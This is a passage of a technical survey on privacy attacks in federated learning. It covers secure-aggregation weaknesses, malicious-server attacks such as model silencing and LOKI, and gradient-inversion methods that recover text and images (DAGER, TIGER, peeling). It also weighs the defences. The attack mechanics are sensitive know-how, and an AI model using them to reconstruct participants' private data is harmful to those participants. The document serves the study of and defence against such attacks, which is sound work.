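Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage for small networks, with up to 50 simulated clients. With FedSGD, batches of 32 small photographs and more than 20 clients, the estimate was below 5% of the information in a client's batch. They put the information in one photograph at 1,403 bits, so 5% of a batch is 2,245 bits, more than the information in one whole photograph. With FedAvg the estimate was below 0.1%, largely because they divided by the client's entire dataset of 1,000 photographs instead of a batch. The number of bits was about the same. These estimates don't show that anyone could recover a photograph, because the leaked bits may be spread thinly over many photographs.

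The theorem assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a hospital whose patients differ from those of other hospitals. Its assumption about the shape of the gradients also excludes networks with ReLUs, which include most image classifiers. Attackers have also had some success with honest sums. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that separates the inputs to a linear layer statistically, as one might separate voices in a recording. It works on FedSGD sums over as many as 1,024 images, equivalent to 32 clients with 32 images each.

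### Several sums over the same clients

The guarantee of secure aggregation applies to each sum separately, so a server may be able to work out one client's value by comparing sums. If the values from clients 1, 2 and 3 add up to 12, and those from clients 1 and 2 add up to 11, a server that has both sums can subtract them to find that client 3's value is 1.

With a central server, it is hard to separate the clients' updates by comparing rounds, because the updates change from round to round. Pasquini and colleagues describe an attack from 2021 that does this by observing many rounds, but it requires the server to keep sending the same model, the clients to keep using the same data, and records of which clients took part in each round. The attack is also harder in a large deployment, because most phones take part only once.

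Networks without a central server are more exposed. In these networks, each participant, or node, combines its model with those of its neighbours, using secure aggregation within the neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods partly overlap, so in a single round, colluding nodes obtain different sums that include some of the same participants. *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, published in November 2026, describes how to exploit these overlaps even when the attackers don't know which neighbours each sum includes or how they are weighted.

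The attackers then have to find both the hidden values and the hidden coefficients, which cryptographers call the hidden subset sum problem. The problem is hard in general, but the same few coefficients apply to every entry in a model, so each of the many entries gives the attackers more information about the coefficients. When each node has only a few neighbours, lattice reduction, a standard technique for finding short vectors in a grid of points, can recover the coefficients and then the individual models. In the first round all nodes start from the same weights, so the attackers can derive the local updates directly from the recovered models and use them to reconstruct training data. In later rounds they recover intermediate states of the model. The researchers demonstrated the attack on images, tables and text.

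The colluding nodes follow the protocol throughout, so their neighbours have nothing to detect. This weakness doesn't arise with a central server, because all clients contribute to one sum, but a dishonest server can use a simpler method.

### Silencing every client but one

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a server can get one client's update out of the sum without attacking the masks. The server sends the proper model to the chosen victim and an altered model to everyone else. The altered model's neurons never activate on any input, so those clients' gradients are zero whatever data they have.

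In the example above, let client 1 be the victim. It still holds 4 and sends 19. Clients 2 and 3 now hold 0, and mask it as usual:

- Client 2 sends 0 − 10 + 20 = 10.
- Client 3 sends 0 − 5 − 20 = −25, which is 7 modulo 32.

The server adds 19, 10 and 7 to get 36, which is 4 modulo 32. All the masks have cancelled. The server has learned only the sum, but the sum is client 1's value.

Better cryptography would not prevent this attack. Pasquini and colleagues analysed it with the protocol replaced by a trusted party that adds up the clients' values and reveals only the total, and it worked just as well. The attack takes one round and works for any number of clients. The server knows whose update it has because it picked the victim. With FedAvg, the silenced clients return the altered weights unchanged, and the server subtracts them from the total.

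The server still has to reconstruct the training data from the update it has isolated, so realistic training conditions hinder it as much as they would without secure aggregation, unless it also tampers with the victim's model, which Pasquini and colleagues note it can do. They conclude that secure aggregation as deployed gives a "false sense of security" and adds nothing against a malicious server. This conclusion applies to servers that send different models to different clients, but the protection against a passive server is unaffected.

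The silenced clients can easily notice that their entire gradient is zero, which almost never happens in honest training. The victim, the only client whose data is exposed, receives an ordinary model and sees nothing wrong. Pasquini and colleagues therefore suggest that clients with a zero gradient should refuse to take part in the aggregation. The server would then have too few participants to remove the masks, so it could not recover the victim's gradient.

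This works only against the crude version of the attack. In a subtler variant, the server alters the other clients' models so that two parameters, out of the hundreds of thousands in a small image classifier, get zero gradients. It trains the victim's model so that the same two parameters get a nonzero gradient only if a particular image is in the batch. Gradients in trained networks already contain many zeros, so two more are hard to notice. In tests with batches of up to 128 images, the server correctly determined whether the image was present about 99% of the time. This is a more modest result than reconstructing an unknown image, because the server must already have the image it is looking for.

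As a compromise between the two, the server can send the other clients a well-trained model, whose gradients are naturally small, and the victim an untrained one, whose gradient then dominates the sum. The server gets a noisy copy of the victim's update, and no client computes a gradient of zero.

### Giving every client its own part of the sum

Silencing yields one victim per round. LOKI, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, targets all clients at once by making their updates occupy different positions. It adds a convolutional layer and two linear layers to the front of the network. In each client's copy, the image passes through a different set of the convolution's filters, and the weights behind those filters receive a gradient only from that client. When the protocol adds up the updates, each client's gradient is therefore added to zeros from the other clients.

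Within each client's part of the sum, the server recovers images by a method similar to the division of weight gradient by bias gradient described earlier. However, the bias gradients are mixed, because each neuron has a single bias that all the clients' images affect. Zhao and colleagues found that the server does not need them. The weight gradient already has the image's pattern and lacks only the right scale, so the server scales it until the brightest pixel has the maximum value. This may make the reconstructed image somewhat too bright.

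In one round of FedAvg with 100 clients, each holding 64 small colour photographs, LOKI recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images (82.7%) and matched each one to the client that held it. Across three image datasets, it recovered between 76% and 86%. Earlier attacks recovered less than 1% in the same setting.

LOKI benefits from local steps, which hindered most attacks in the previous section. Two images that activate the same neuron normally blend, which spoils the reconstruction of both. LOKI is designed so that the first image to activate a neuron changes that neuron's weights enough to stop later images from activating it, which leaves the first image intact. The attack recovered a larger share of images under FedAvg than under FedSGD.

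The attack is easy to notice, though. Going by the sizes that Zhao and colleagues give, attacking 100 clients with 64 such images each adds about 79 million weights to the model, while models for phones typically have a few million in total. A phone could detect this more than tenfold growth even if, as they assume, it lacks the capacity to inspect the model thoroughly.

### Making sure that everyone has the same model

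Both attacks fail if clients refuse to continue unless they have all received the same model. To check this, each client can sign a hash of its model (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes) and send it to all the others. The server has to relay these messages, but it can't forge the signatures. Pasquini and colleagues point out that this adds a round of communication, which matters when phones may go offline at any moment. Clients can sometimes combine this exchange of hashes with the exchange of keys, but not in rounds where they reuse old keys.

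The other proposal needs no extra round. For each pair of clients, each client computes its mask from the secret the pair shares and the model it received. The two masks cancel if both clients received the same model; otherwise they are unrelated and do not cancel.

Suppose again that client 1 has the proper model and the others have the altered one. Client 1 adds 10 and 5 as before, but client 2 subtracts, say, 27 instead of 10, and client 3 subtracts 14 instead of 5. Clients 2 and 3 have the same model, so their shared mask is still 20.

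- Client 1 sends 4 + 10 + 5 = 19.
- Client 2 sends 0 − 27 + 20 = −7, which is 25.
- Client 3 sends 0 − 14 − 20 = −34, which is 30.

The total is 74, or 10 modulo 32. That 10 is the sum of the victim's 4 and a leftover 6, which the server can't separate. The attack returns noise, so nobody has to detect it.

The same strictness means that if one client accidentally has the wrong model, for example because of a corrupted download, the sum is spoiled for everybody. The method also rules out asynchronous training, where clients work on different versions of the model by design. Pasquini and colleagues presented both remedies only informally and considered the asynchronous case an open problem.

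Later protocols build in a check. Sultan, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *RLSA-PFL*, place a few intermediate servers between the clients and the central one. Each client sends a masked copy of a fraction of its update to every server, including the central one, and chooses the masks so that they cancel across its own messages. With three servers and an update x, it might send

x/3 + k₁ − k₃, x/3 + k₂ − k₁ and x/3 + k₃ − k₂

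where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are random masks that only this client knows. Each server adds up what it receives from all the clients, and the central server combines the results. Clients never need to agree on anything with one another. If one drops out, the servers just leave it out, so the protocol can lose all but two clients and carry on.

The central server computes an authentication code for the model, since tying masks to the model would achieve nothing when no two clients share a mask. The intermediate servers pass on the code, which only someone with exactly that model can verify. A client stops taking part if it receives codes that don't match its model or one another. Sultan and colleagues say this exposes inconsistent models as long as one intermediate server and two clients are honest.

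They compare their protocol with several others, including Flamingo, a 2023 protocol in which a small committee of users, called decryptors, helps the server remove the masks.

| Protocol | Rounds of messages | Setup | Who helps the server | Detects differing models, by Sultan and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | 4 | Every training round | The clients themselves | No |
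| Flamingo | 3 | Once | A committee of users | Yes |
| RLSA-PFL | 2 | Once | Intermediate servers | Yes |

However, each client has to upload a vector as long as its whole update to every server, so five servers require five uploads. If all the servers collude, they can add up one client's messages and read its update, whatever the other clients do. Sultan and colleagues suggest using commercial cloud companies as intermediate servers. That may be acceptable to a group of hospitals, but it replaces a mathematical guarantee with trust that the companies won't collude.

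Checks of this kind don't help if the server sends the same tampered model to every client. Such attacks have recovered text from updates summed over many clients, and SEER, an attack on images, also works under secure aggregation with a single model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SEER, describes attacks that need a different model for each client as easy to mitigate. That is true of the cryptography, but the remedy only helps clients whose software includes it.

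### Hiding entries with too few contributors

Silencing and LOKI both leave entries in the sum that only one client has contributed to. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that hides these entries by revealing an entry only if at least t clients supplied a non-zero value for it. The protocol doesn't depend on anyone inspecting a model.

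The protocol builds on Flamingo. Each client adds a further mask, which it shares with the decryptors, to only the non-zero entries of its update, and reports which entries those are. The decryptors count how many clients contributed to each entry and give the server the masks for entries that reach the threshold, so the server cannot read the others.

A server might lie about the counts. Suppose the threshold is two and only client 1 has a non-zero value at some entry, a 3, which it masks with 9. The server claims that client 2, whose mask is 14, contributed as well. An honest decryptor then returns the sum of both masks, 9 + 14 = 23. But client 2 never added its mask, so the server gets 3 + 9 − 23 = −11, or 21 modulo 32, which doesn't reveal the 3. Clients might also collude with the server by reporting contributions they didn't make, so the decryptors raise the threshold by the largest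 number of colluders they expect.

Suimon and colleagues measured the overhead in a simulation with 256 clients, 40 decryptors and updates of five million entries. They applied the extra masks to a tenth of the entries, reasoning that reconstruction attacks mostly use a few linear layers. Compared with plain Flamingo, each round took 1.6 seconds longer for a user and 6.0 seconds longer for the server, and users sent and received 21% more data. Defending against an attack that inserts new layers, as LOKI does, would require masking more entries. Masking 40% of entries raised a user's computation to as much as 6.4 times Flamingo's.

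Hidden entries can't contribute to training. In a test on handwritten digits with 100 clients, hiding them lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point when all clients had similar data. When each client had only two of the ten digits, their updates overlapped less, and thresholds of 20 or 30 lowered accuracy by up to five points.

They ran no attacks against the protocol, but it should stop silencing and LOKI as published, since both depend on entries to which only one client contributes. The variant with well-trained and untrained models looks harder to stop, because the decryptors count contributors without knowing how much each contributed. Many tiny values would meet the threshold but hide very little. Clients are supposed to round small values to zero first, which helps, but a server only needs to keep the other clients' values slightly above the cut-off.

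The protocol also reveals which entries each client changed, information that ordinary secure aggregation conceals. Suimon and colleagues argue that this poses little threat of reconstruction, because the known attack that uses such information requires the server to send the same client the same model for hundreds of rounds. They leave other inferences out of scope. But for a model that takes word counts as input, like the one McMahan and colleagues warned about, the defence would give the server a list of each user's words.

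### Willow and the cost of waiting

For a company with millions of phones, the main drawback of the 2017 protocol is that clients have to stay online together through several exchanges in every training round. The work that each client does on keys and shares also grows with the square of the number of participants. James Bell-Clark and colleagues designed a successor, *Willow* (2025), in which each client sends one message whenever it is ready and can then disconnect. A committee of decryptors sets up keys before collection starts and helps the server decrypt the sum after collection ends.

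Flamingo's decryptors must process a share for every client in the round. In Willow, a committee member's work doesn't depend on the length of the updates and can grow more slowly than the number of clients. But the clients must trust the committee, because a server that controlled enough of its members could decrypt an individual client's update.

Google has used both the original protocol and Willow. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that the previous system for Google's keyboard, Gboard, combined them with distributed differential privacy, in which every client adds a little noise to its update. A faster protocol doesn't remove the need to check the model, since silencing works even against a perfect aggregator. If that check is missing, the noise offers some protection, because silenced clients still add their share of it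 to their zeros, and the server obtains the victim's update with the whole group's noise added. Pasquini and colleagues accept that enough noise can protect the data in this situation, but the server still knows whose update it has, and any clients who collude with it can leave out their noise.

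## Text recovered from an aggregate of many clients

Shrikanth and colleagues recover text from the sum of many clients' gradients, whereas the attacks on secure aggregation described so far isolate one client's share. The attacker is the curious participant described earlier, who works out the other clients' average gradient from the models before and after a round, then uses it to recover their sentences word for word. Masking doesn't help because the masks cancel when the gradients are summed. Weight and gradient checks find nothing because nobody has altered the model.

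Earlier papers had also considered curious participants. *SRATTA* (2023) describes a passive attack on securely aggregated models that the server or any client could carry out. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), a client manipulates its own updates to learn about other people's data, so an honest server could look for signs of the manipulation.

### A row for every word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with about 50,000 entries. Its first layer, the embedding, is a table with one row of numbers for each token. A training sentence uses only the rows of its own tokens, so every other row gets a gradient of zero. If a client trains on "The cat sat" and each word is one token, three rows of the gradient are non-zero, and anyone who sees them can identify the three words, but not their order.

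Averaging gradients across clients hides text much less than it hides images, because images blur together when combined, while the individual words in combined text can still be identified. Shrikanth and colleagues used the average gradient of 128 film-review sentences held by four clients to identify 866 of the 921 distinct tokens, with no false positives.

Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, turned such lists of words into sentences. Their attack uses the language model to find a likely order for the words. It recovered large parts of a sentence from batches of up to 128 sentences, and works best once the model has begun to memorise its training text.

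Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use the same table to read tokens and to predict the next one. Prediction gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so every row gets a gradient, and having one no longer shows that the client used that token. On GPT-2, Shrikanth and colleagues still found 875 of 906 tokens, but their list had 4,096 candidates, and almost four in five of those were wrong.

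### Where DAGER stops

Attention layers, which let the tokens in a text influence one another, leak in a different way. They multiply each token's vector by a matrix of weights W. If X holds one token vector per row, and D holds the rates at which the loss changes with the layer's outputs, the gradient for W is

∂L/∂W = XᵀD

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors. If the text has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, these sums occupy only part of the available space, and the gradient is called low-rank.

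Suppose the vectors have three entries and the text consists of two tokens, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The gradient might have the columns (2, 1, 5) and (1, −1, 1). In both columns, as in every weighted sum of the two token vectors, the third entry is twice the first plus the second. An attacker can test every token in the vocabulary against this rule. Both tokens from the text pass, while a token with the vector (1, 1, 0) fails because its third entry would have to be 3.

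An attacker who knows the surface on which text inputs lie can test whether each candidate token lies on it, because the list of tokens is finite, whereas infinitely many photographs could fit such a surface. A wrong token is very unlikely to pass this test by chance. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses the test in an attack by a passive server. It finds the tokens from the first attention layer and uses the second to check how they fit together into sentences.

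The test fails when there are too many tokens. If the text in the example also contained (1, 1, 0), the blends would fill all three dimensions and every token in the vocabulary would pass. In a real model, the limit is the length of the token vectors (the hidden dimension), which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMa-2 7B. Petrov and colleagues scored their reconstructions by ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words, on a scale of 0 to 100. With batches of film reviews, the score on GPT-2 fell from 98.0 for 32 reviews to 2.8 for 64. On LLaMa-2 it was still 99.7 for 128 reviews. Larger models therefore leak more. Petrov and colleagues warn that without a defence, receiving such gradients is "essentially equivalent to receiving the client data directly".

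Local training steps hinder most attacks on images but gave little protection against DAGER, which still scored 95.4 on GPT-2 after ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four. The vectors entering the first attention layer barely change while the client trains, so the gradients from all the steps lie on the same surface. A higher learning rate lowered the score to 84.2.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) describes an attack that recovers long texts more accurately than DAGER. It generates candidate sentences, then looks for the small set whose combined gradients best explain the total. On batches of eight film reviews of up to 512 tokens, it reached a ROUGE score of 73.5 on GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, compared with 39.2 for DAGER. It still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128. The attack targets the gradient from a single client's batch, which the paper calls an aggregated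 gradient. Secure aggregation would hide that gradient.

### Subtracting what is already known

When an attacker sees only the average over many clients, the number of tokens soon exceeds the hidden dimension. Shrikanth and colleagues overcome this limit by removing sentences as they find them, which they call peeling. In the three-entry example, an attacker who had already recovered the sentence containing (1, 1, 0) could subtract its gradient. The remaining blends would then lie on a flat surface again, and the test would work.

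The attack generates candidate sentences, checks them against the gradient, subtracts the contributions of those that pass, and repeats on what remains. The check works because a sentence from the training data contributes in the same proportion to the gradient of each of its tokens, while a wrong sentence rarely fits all of its tokens consistently. Diana and colleagues had pointed out that an attacker who lacks the original text needs a way to recognise a correct reconstruction, and this check provides one. In a run on 128 sentences, the first pass found 51 and seven more passes found another 49.

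Peeling is only part of the explanation. The attack gets its information about tokens from the model's first MLP rather than from DAGER's test. This part of the network processes each token separately and is usually four times as wide as the hidden dimension. The limit there depends on the number of different tokens, which is smaller than the total because common words recur. The 128 sentences had up to 2,048 tokens but only 921 different ones, which is more than the model's hidden dimension of 768 but far less than the width of its MLP.

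The attack still fails on large aggregates. When a token occurs in many sentences, its contexts merge and become hard to separate. If a pass confirms no new sentences, there is nothing to subtract and the process stops.

### How much text came back

Shrikanth and colleagues tested the models Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B. The private text came from film reviews, emails from the energy company Enron, and medical articles. In the main tests, between 4 and 32 clients contributed 8 to 128 sentences each, with at most 16 tokens per sentence.

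Their headline result is that the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly from aggregates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, and that every sentence it returned was correct. The 80.2% probably comes from GPT-J-6B with 16 clients and 64 sentences per client, the only one of the main settings where the ratio is exactly four.

The results for Pythia-160M show how recovery declines:

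| Private text | Exact sentences out of 128 | Exact sentences out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 42 |
| Enron emails | 123 | 48 |
| Medical articles | 117 | 76 |

With 512 sentences, the attack recovered between 8% and 15%. It made little difference whether the extra text came from more clients or from more sentences per client. A round with many participants is therefore no safer than a round with few if the total amount of text is the same.

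Even a low recovery rate can seriously compromise someone's privacy. The recovered emails included names, phone numbers and a street address, all exactly correct. The attack also takes little compute. On one graphics processor, it processed 32 sentences in about a minute or less and 64 longer ones in 11 to 19 minutes.

Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER, SOMP and the attack of Gupta and colleagues recovered no exact sentences in any of these settings, even with fewer tokens than the hidden dimension. Counting only exact sentences understates how well the older attacks work. When a model trains to predict the next token, DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence from the gradients it uses, so it can recover every other token and still score zero. On measures that give credit for partial matches, the new attack scored higher than the older ones in almost all settings.

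The attack's perfect precision also depends on short sentences. With four clients and eight Enron sentences each, it recovered every sentence when the length limit was 48 tokens or lower. At a limit of 64 tokens, 80% of the sentences it reported were correct, and at 96 tokens, 66.7% were.

### The conditions it needs

The design of Pythia and GPT-J favours the attack. In each block, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP processes each token before attention has mixed in information from neighbouring tokens. In GPT-2, Mistral-7B and most other language models, attention comes first. Against these models, Shrikanth and colleagues could use only a reduced version of their attack. On GPT-2, the attack produced 57 sentences across all tests, 38 of them correct, and found none in aggregates of 512. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences.

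The attack also assumes full fine-tuning, in which clients train all the model's weights. Many projects save bandwidth by training only small added modules, for example with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Shrikanth and colleagues don't test this, but other work suggests that it is not a defence in itself. DAGER scored about 95 on LoRA updates when the batch had fewer tokens than the added matrices' rank of 256. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the gradients of added modules can also reveal which words a client used. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) removes the limit on the number of tokens, but its attack needs a malicious server that supplies a poisoned pretrained model.

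The third condition is that the server simply averages raw gradients. When the server weighted clients by the size of their data, the attack recovered 101 of 128 sentences instead of 100. But it recovered none when the server used FedAdam, a common alternative that rescales each entry of the average by its recent size. In the first round, this rescaling leaves little more than the sign of each entry. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might do better.

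The effect of local steps is less clear. The attack's equations assume that each client sends the gradient of one step, yet the paper reports that recovery was unchanged across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. This is surprising because the attack subtracts gradients computed at the round's starting weights, and these should match the clients' updates less closely as the weights change. Perhaps the weights hardly changed in these tests.

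Finally, the attacker needs the models from before and after the same round. A hospital that takes part in every round of a joint project has both, but a phone that joins a single round of a large deployment may never receive the second one. If it gets a later model instead, the difference between its two models contains the updates of every round in between, which should be much harder to separate.

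### Noise that stops one attack and not another

Shrikanth and colleagues tested two standard defences, clipping the gradients and adding Gaussian noise to them. Clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length, had no effect, and the attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. Clipping preserves the proportions within a gradient, and the attack estimates the scale of each sentence's contribution anyway. Gaussian noise reduced recovery to zero at every level they tested.

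The result for noise may reflect the limits of the attack more than the strength of the defence. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a zero can be misleading. Its attack assumes a passive server that sees one client's gradient and knows the number and length of the texts. It uses the same surface as DAGER, but instead of accepting or rejecting each token, it searches for vectors as close to the surface as possible. A little noise moves the true tokens slightly off the surface, so they fail DAGER's strict test but remain close enough for TIGER to find.

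The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for texts of 16 tokens on Gemma-3-4B, by the standard deviation of the noise.

| Noise | DAGER, one text | TIGER, one text | DAGER, eight texts | TIGER, eight texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

Rounding had a similar effect. With gradients stored in a 16-bit format, DAGER fell to zero, while TIGER dropped only from 99.1 to 94.5 on batches of four. Shrikanth and colleagues ran their attack at 32-bit precision. A client that received 16-bit models would have to subtract one rounded model from another. The rounding could easily cause a check that depends on close agreement to fail, but a more tolerant attack might still work.

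Still, noise and averaging work well together as a defence. At the highest noise level, TIGER's score fell from 71.1 to 19.4 as the batch grew from one text to eight, and a score near 20 may reflect little more than common words. The accuracy of a fine-tuned Gemma model on a quiz hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table. These tests don't involve the calibrated noise of differential privacy. They also don't show that TIGER threatens a large aggregate, since it also fails as the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension. Whether anyone can combine TIGER's tolerance of noise with peeling is an open question.

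### Defences that remain

Using more text in each training round protects clients, but larger models need more text for this protection, and a few hospitals may not have enough.

Another option is to keep the most revealing parts of the model fixed. Gupta and colleagues proposed freezing the embedding table, which stopped their attack with little harm to models that had already trained on public text. Freezing the table should also disrupt the attack of Shrikanth and colleagues, which uses the table's gradient to list the tokens and check sentences, although they didn't test this. It doesn't protect against DAGER, which never uses that gradient.

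*AEGIS* (2026) argues that a defence has to block all such routes at once, because an attacker can switch to any that remain. Its defence freezes the attention weights and adds noise to the gradients of the embedding table and of the first of the two matrices in each MLP. In tests on 11 language models, this cut ROUGE-1 from at least 87 to at most 0.5 without making the models worse at predicting text. All the tests used a single client's gradient from one step. AEGIS leaves the second matrix in each MLP unmasked, which is where Shrikanth and colleagues get their information about tokens. The noise in the embedding table may be enough to stop their attack as published, but the attack has not been tested against AEGIS.

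## Pruned and perturbed gradients against attackers who adapt

Noise that reduces one attack's score to zero may have little effect on another, as DAGER and TIGER showed for text. Something similar has happened with images, where researchers have altered the gradient to stop published attacks and others have later built attacks that account for the alteration.

These defences can look stronger than they are when researchers test them only with standard gradient matching, which assumes that the update is an ordinary gradient. Once the client has altered the update, the right data may no longer give the best match, so the attack can fail even though the update still determines the data. To find out whether the defence has removed the information, researchers need to test it with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

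### What each method removes

Pruning half the entries of the gradient (0.60, −0.05, 0.30, −0.02) leaves (0.60, 0, 0.30, 0). Quantising the original gradient in steps of 0.25 gives (0.50, 0, 0.25, 0). Sign compression, the extreme form of quantisation, sends only (+1, −1, +1, −1), so the size of every entry is lost. Gaussian noise hides the small entries first.

These changes discard less information than they seem to. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits without compression. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 weights, so even a sign-only update contains about 270,000 bits, eleven times as many. The update is large enough to hold the photograph, though that doesn't prove that anyone can recover it.

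Soteria, which Jingwei Sun and colleagues published in 2021, alters a single layer. The client looks at the representation r of its image just before the last fully connected layer and replaces it with a version r′ that solves

maximise ‖X − X′‖ subject to ‖r − r′‖₀ ≤ ε

Here X is the image, X′ is what an attacker would reconstruct from r′, and ε limits how many entries may change. The client thus removes the few entries that help a reconstruction most. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that Soteria masks only one layer's gradient, and that the model and the image completely determine the mask, so an attacker can work backwards to the original gradient.

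Input mixing acts earlier, on the data. MixUp trains on weighted blends of several images. InstaHide also flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values:

x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x + λ₂s₂ + … + λₖsₖ)

where x is the private image, the s are other images, the weights λ add up to one, and σ is a random pattern of +1 and −1 that multiplies the blend entry by entry. An attacker who inverts the gradient gets x̃ and still has to unmix it.

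### The 2021 comparison

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first systematic tests in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. They began with the attack of Geiping and colleagues and found that its software gave the attacker the private batch's labels and exact batch normalisation statistics, neither of which a client needs to send.

They withheld the exact statistics and the labels one at a time. Without the exact statistics, the attacker could estimate them during the search, using the averages over all the training data as a guide. This still produced reasonable copies of 16 small photographs, with some details missing, but nothing recognisable from a single ImageNet photograph. Without the labels, reconstructions of a batch of 16 also got worse.

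Huang and colleagues restored both of the attacker's advantages when they tested defences, so that they were testing against the strongest version of the attack. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked 50 images. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues had recommended pruning 70% of the gradient. In Huang and colleagues' tests two years later, images were still recognisable after 90% was pruned. Stopping the attack seemed to require pruning 99.9%, which lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 83.6%.

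MixUp with four images per blend reduced accuracy by only one point but left the photographs highly recognisable. InstaHide with four images reduced accuracy by about three points, and some outlines remained visible in batches of 32. Combining InstaHide with 90% pruning made the reconstructions almost unrecognisable. With this combination, the average LPIPS for batches of 32 was 0.73, compared with 0.45 without a defence and 0.63 with 99.9% pruning.

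Huang and colleagues' tests of image mixing were already partly adaptive. The attack included a decoding step from earlier work on InstaHide, and they told the attacker which images each blend contained and in what proportions. They gave the attacker no such help with gradient pruning.

"Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning" concluded that the best attacks "can currently be defended against with minor data utility loss". That loss is hard to call minor, though, because the combined defence lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 86.1%, more than doubling the number of errors.

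Huang and colleagues also estimated how much computing time an attack on InstaHide would take. An attacker would need 934 hours on a graphics processor to recover one image from a client with 5,000, compared with a quarter of an hour for an undefended batch. For a client with 500,000 images, the attack would take over four million hours. But it recovers the whole dataset together, so 934 hours is about 11 minutes per image. The estimates are also for the best attack known in 2021, and a better one could take less time.

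### Training a network on defended gradients

A year later, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, dispensed with gradient matching. Their passive server collects an auxiliary dataset, meaning images similar to the clients'. It computes the gradient of each image on the current model, applies the client's defence D to that gradient, and trains a second network f to turn the result back into the image:

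minimise over f the average of ‖f(D(∇L(w, x))) − x‖²

When a client's update arrives, the server feeds it to f, which outputs the reconstruction. For batches, the training compares f's output with the true images in whichever order fits best.

This explains why a fixed transformation offers so little protection. An attacker who knows the transformation can apply it to their own data to produce as many training examples as the data allows, so they don't need a formula that undoes it. Sign compression makes gradient matching difficult because a tiny change to a candidate image usually flips no signs, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. A network that learns from examples avoids this problem. Random noise differs each time, but its distribution is fixed, and the network can learn to rely on patterns spread over many gradient entries, where the noise partly averages out.

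Keeping the settings secret wouldn't help much because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the attacker can work out how heavily the client pruned from the share of zeros in an update.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 private images and a separate set of 50,000 to learn from. They attacked ResNet-20 and LeNet, a classifier with only 15,000 weights. For comparison, they ran two older attacks, one by Geiping and colleagues and one that searches with an image generator. They adjusted both slightly for each defence, so even these attackers had some knowledge of it. The table gives the mean squared error on single images for the method and for the better of the two older attacks in each case.

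| Defence | LeNet, older attacks | LeNet, trained network | ResNet-20, older attacks | ResNet-20, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Signs only | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.099 | 0.013 |
| Pruning 99% | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.171 | 0.023 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.012 | 0.133 | 0.021 |

When noise was added to LeNet's gradients, the new attack reduced the typical pixel error from about 35% of the full range to 11%. Pruning was the most effective defence on LeNet, perhaps because the network is so small that 99% pruning leaves only 150 numbers. Pixel error slightly overstates the new attack's success, since a network trained to minimise squared error learns to make blurry, cautious guesses. Still, the main object was recognisable in all four of the sign-compressed examples that Wu and colleagues show, whereas the older attacks failed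 on most of them.

On ResNet-20, the trained network did slightly better with sign compression than without any defence. Wu and colleagues also attacked a small language model trained on 16-token passages. An older gradient-matching attack called TAG recovered 74% of the tokens from undefended gradients but 100% from their signs. They found this suspicious, checked it, and concluded that matching signs is a better objective for that model than TAG's original one. Sign compression had the opposite effect on TAG when the task was classifying sentences with BERT, cutting its accuracy from 8.4% to 1.6%, though the trained network still recovered 63.9%.

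### How much the auxiliary data matters

A real attacker may have no suitable data. In 2025, Guo and colleagues compared six attacks, including the trained network of Wu and colleagues, on sets of 64 photographs. They call the dependence on an auxiliary dataset a significant limitation and conclude that attacks that need one pose a minimal threat.

The results of Wu and colleagues weaken that objection. With 5,000 auxiliary images, the attack on LeNet worked nearly as well as with 50,000. Even with 500, it had a lower error than the older attacks on defended gradients. When the auxiliary images came only from classes that the clients didn't have, the attack did badly until Wu and colleagues added synthetic images with the same general mix of coarse and fine detail. The error was then 0.036 for sign compression and 0.029 for noise, far lower than with the older attacks. For pruning it was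 0.045, slightly higher than with the best older attack.

For text, the attacker needed to know only how often each word occurs. Wu and colleagues trained their network on random strings of words drawn at those frequencies, and it recovered half the tokens from sign-compressed BERT gradients.

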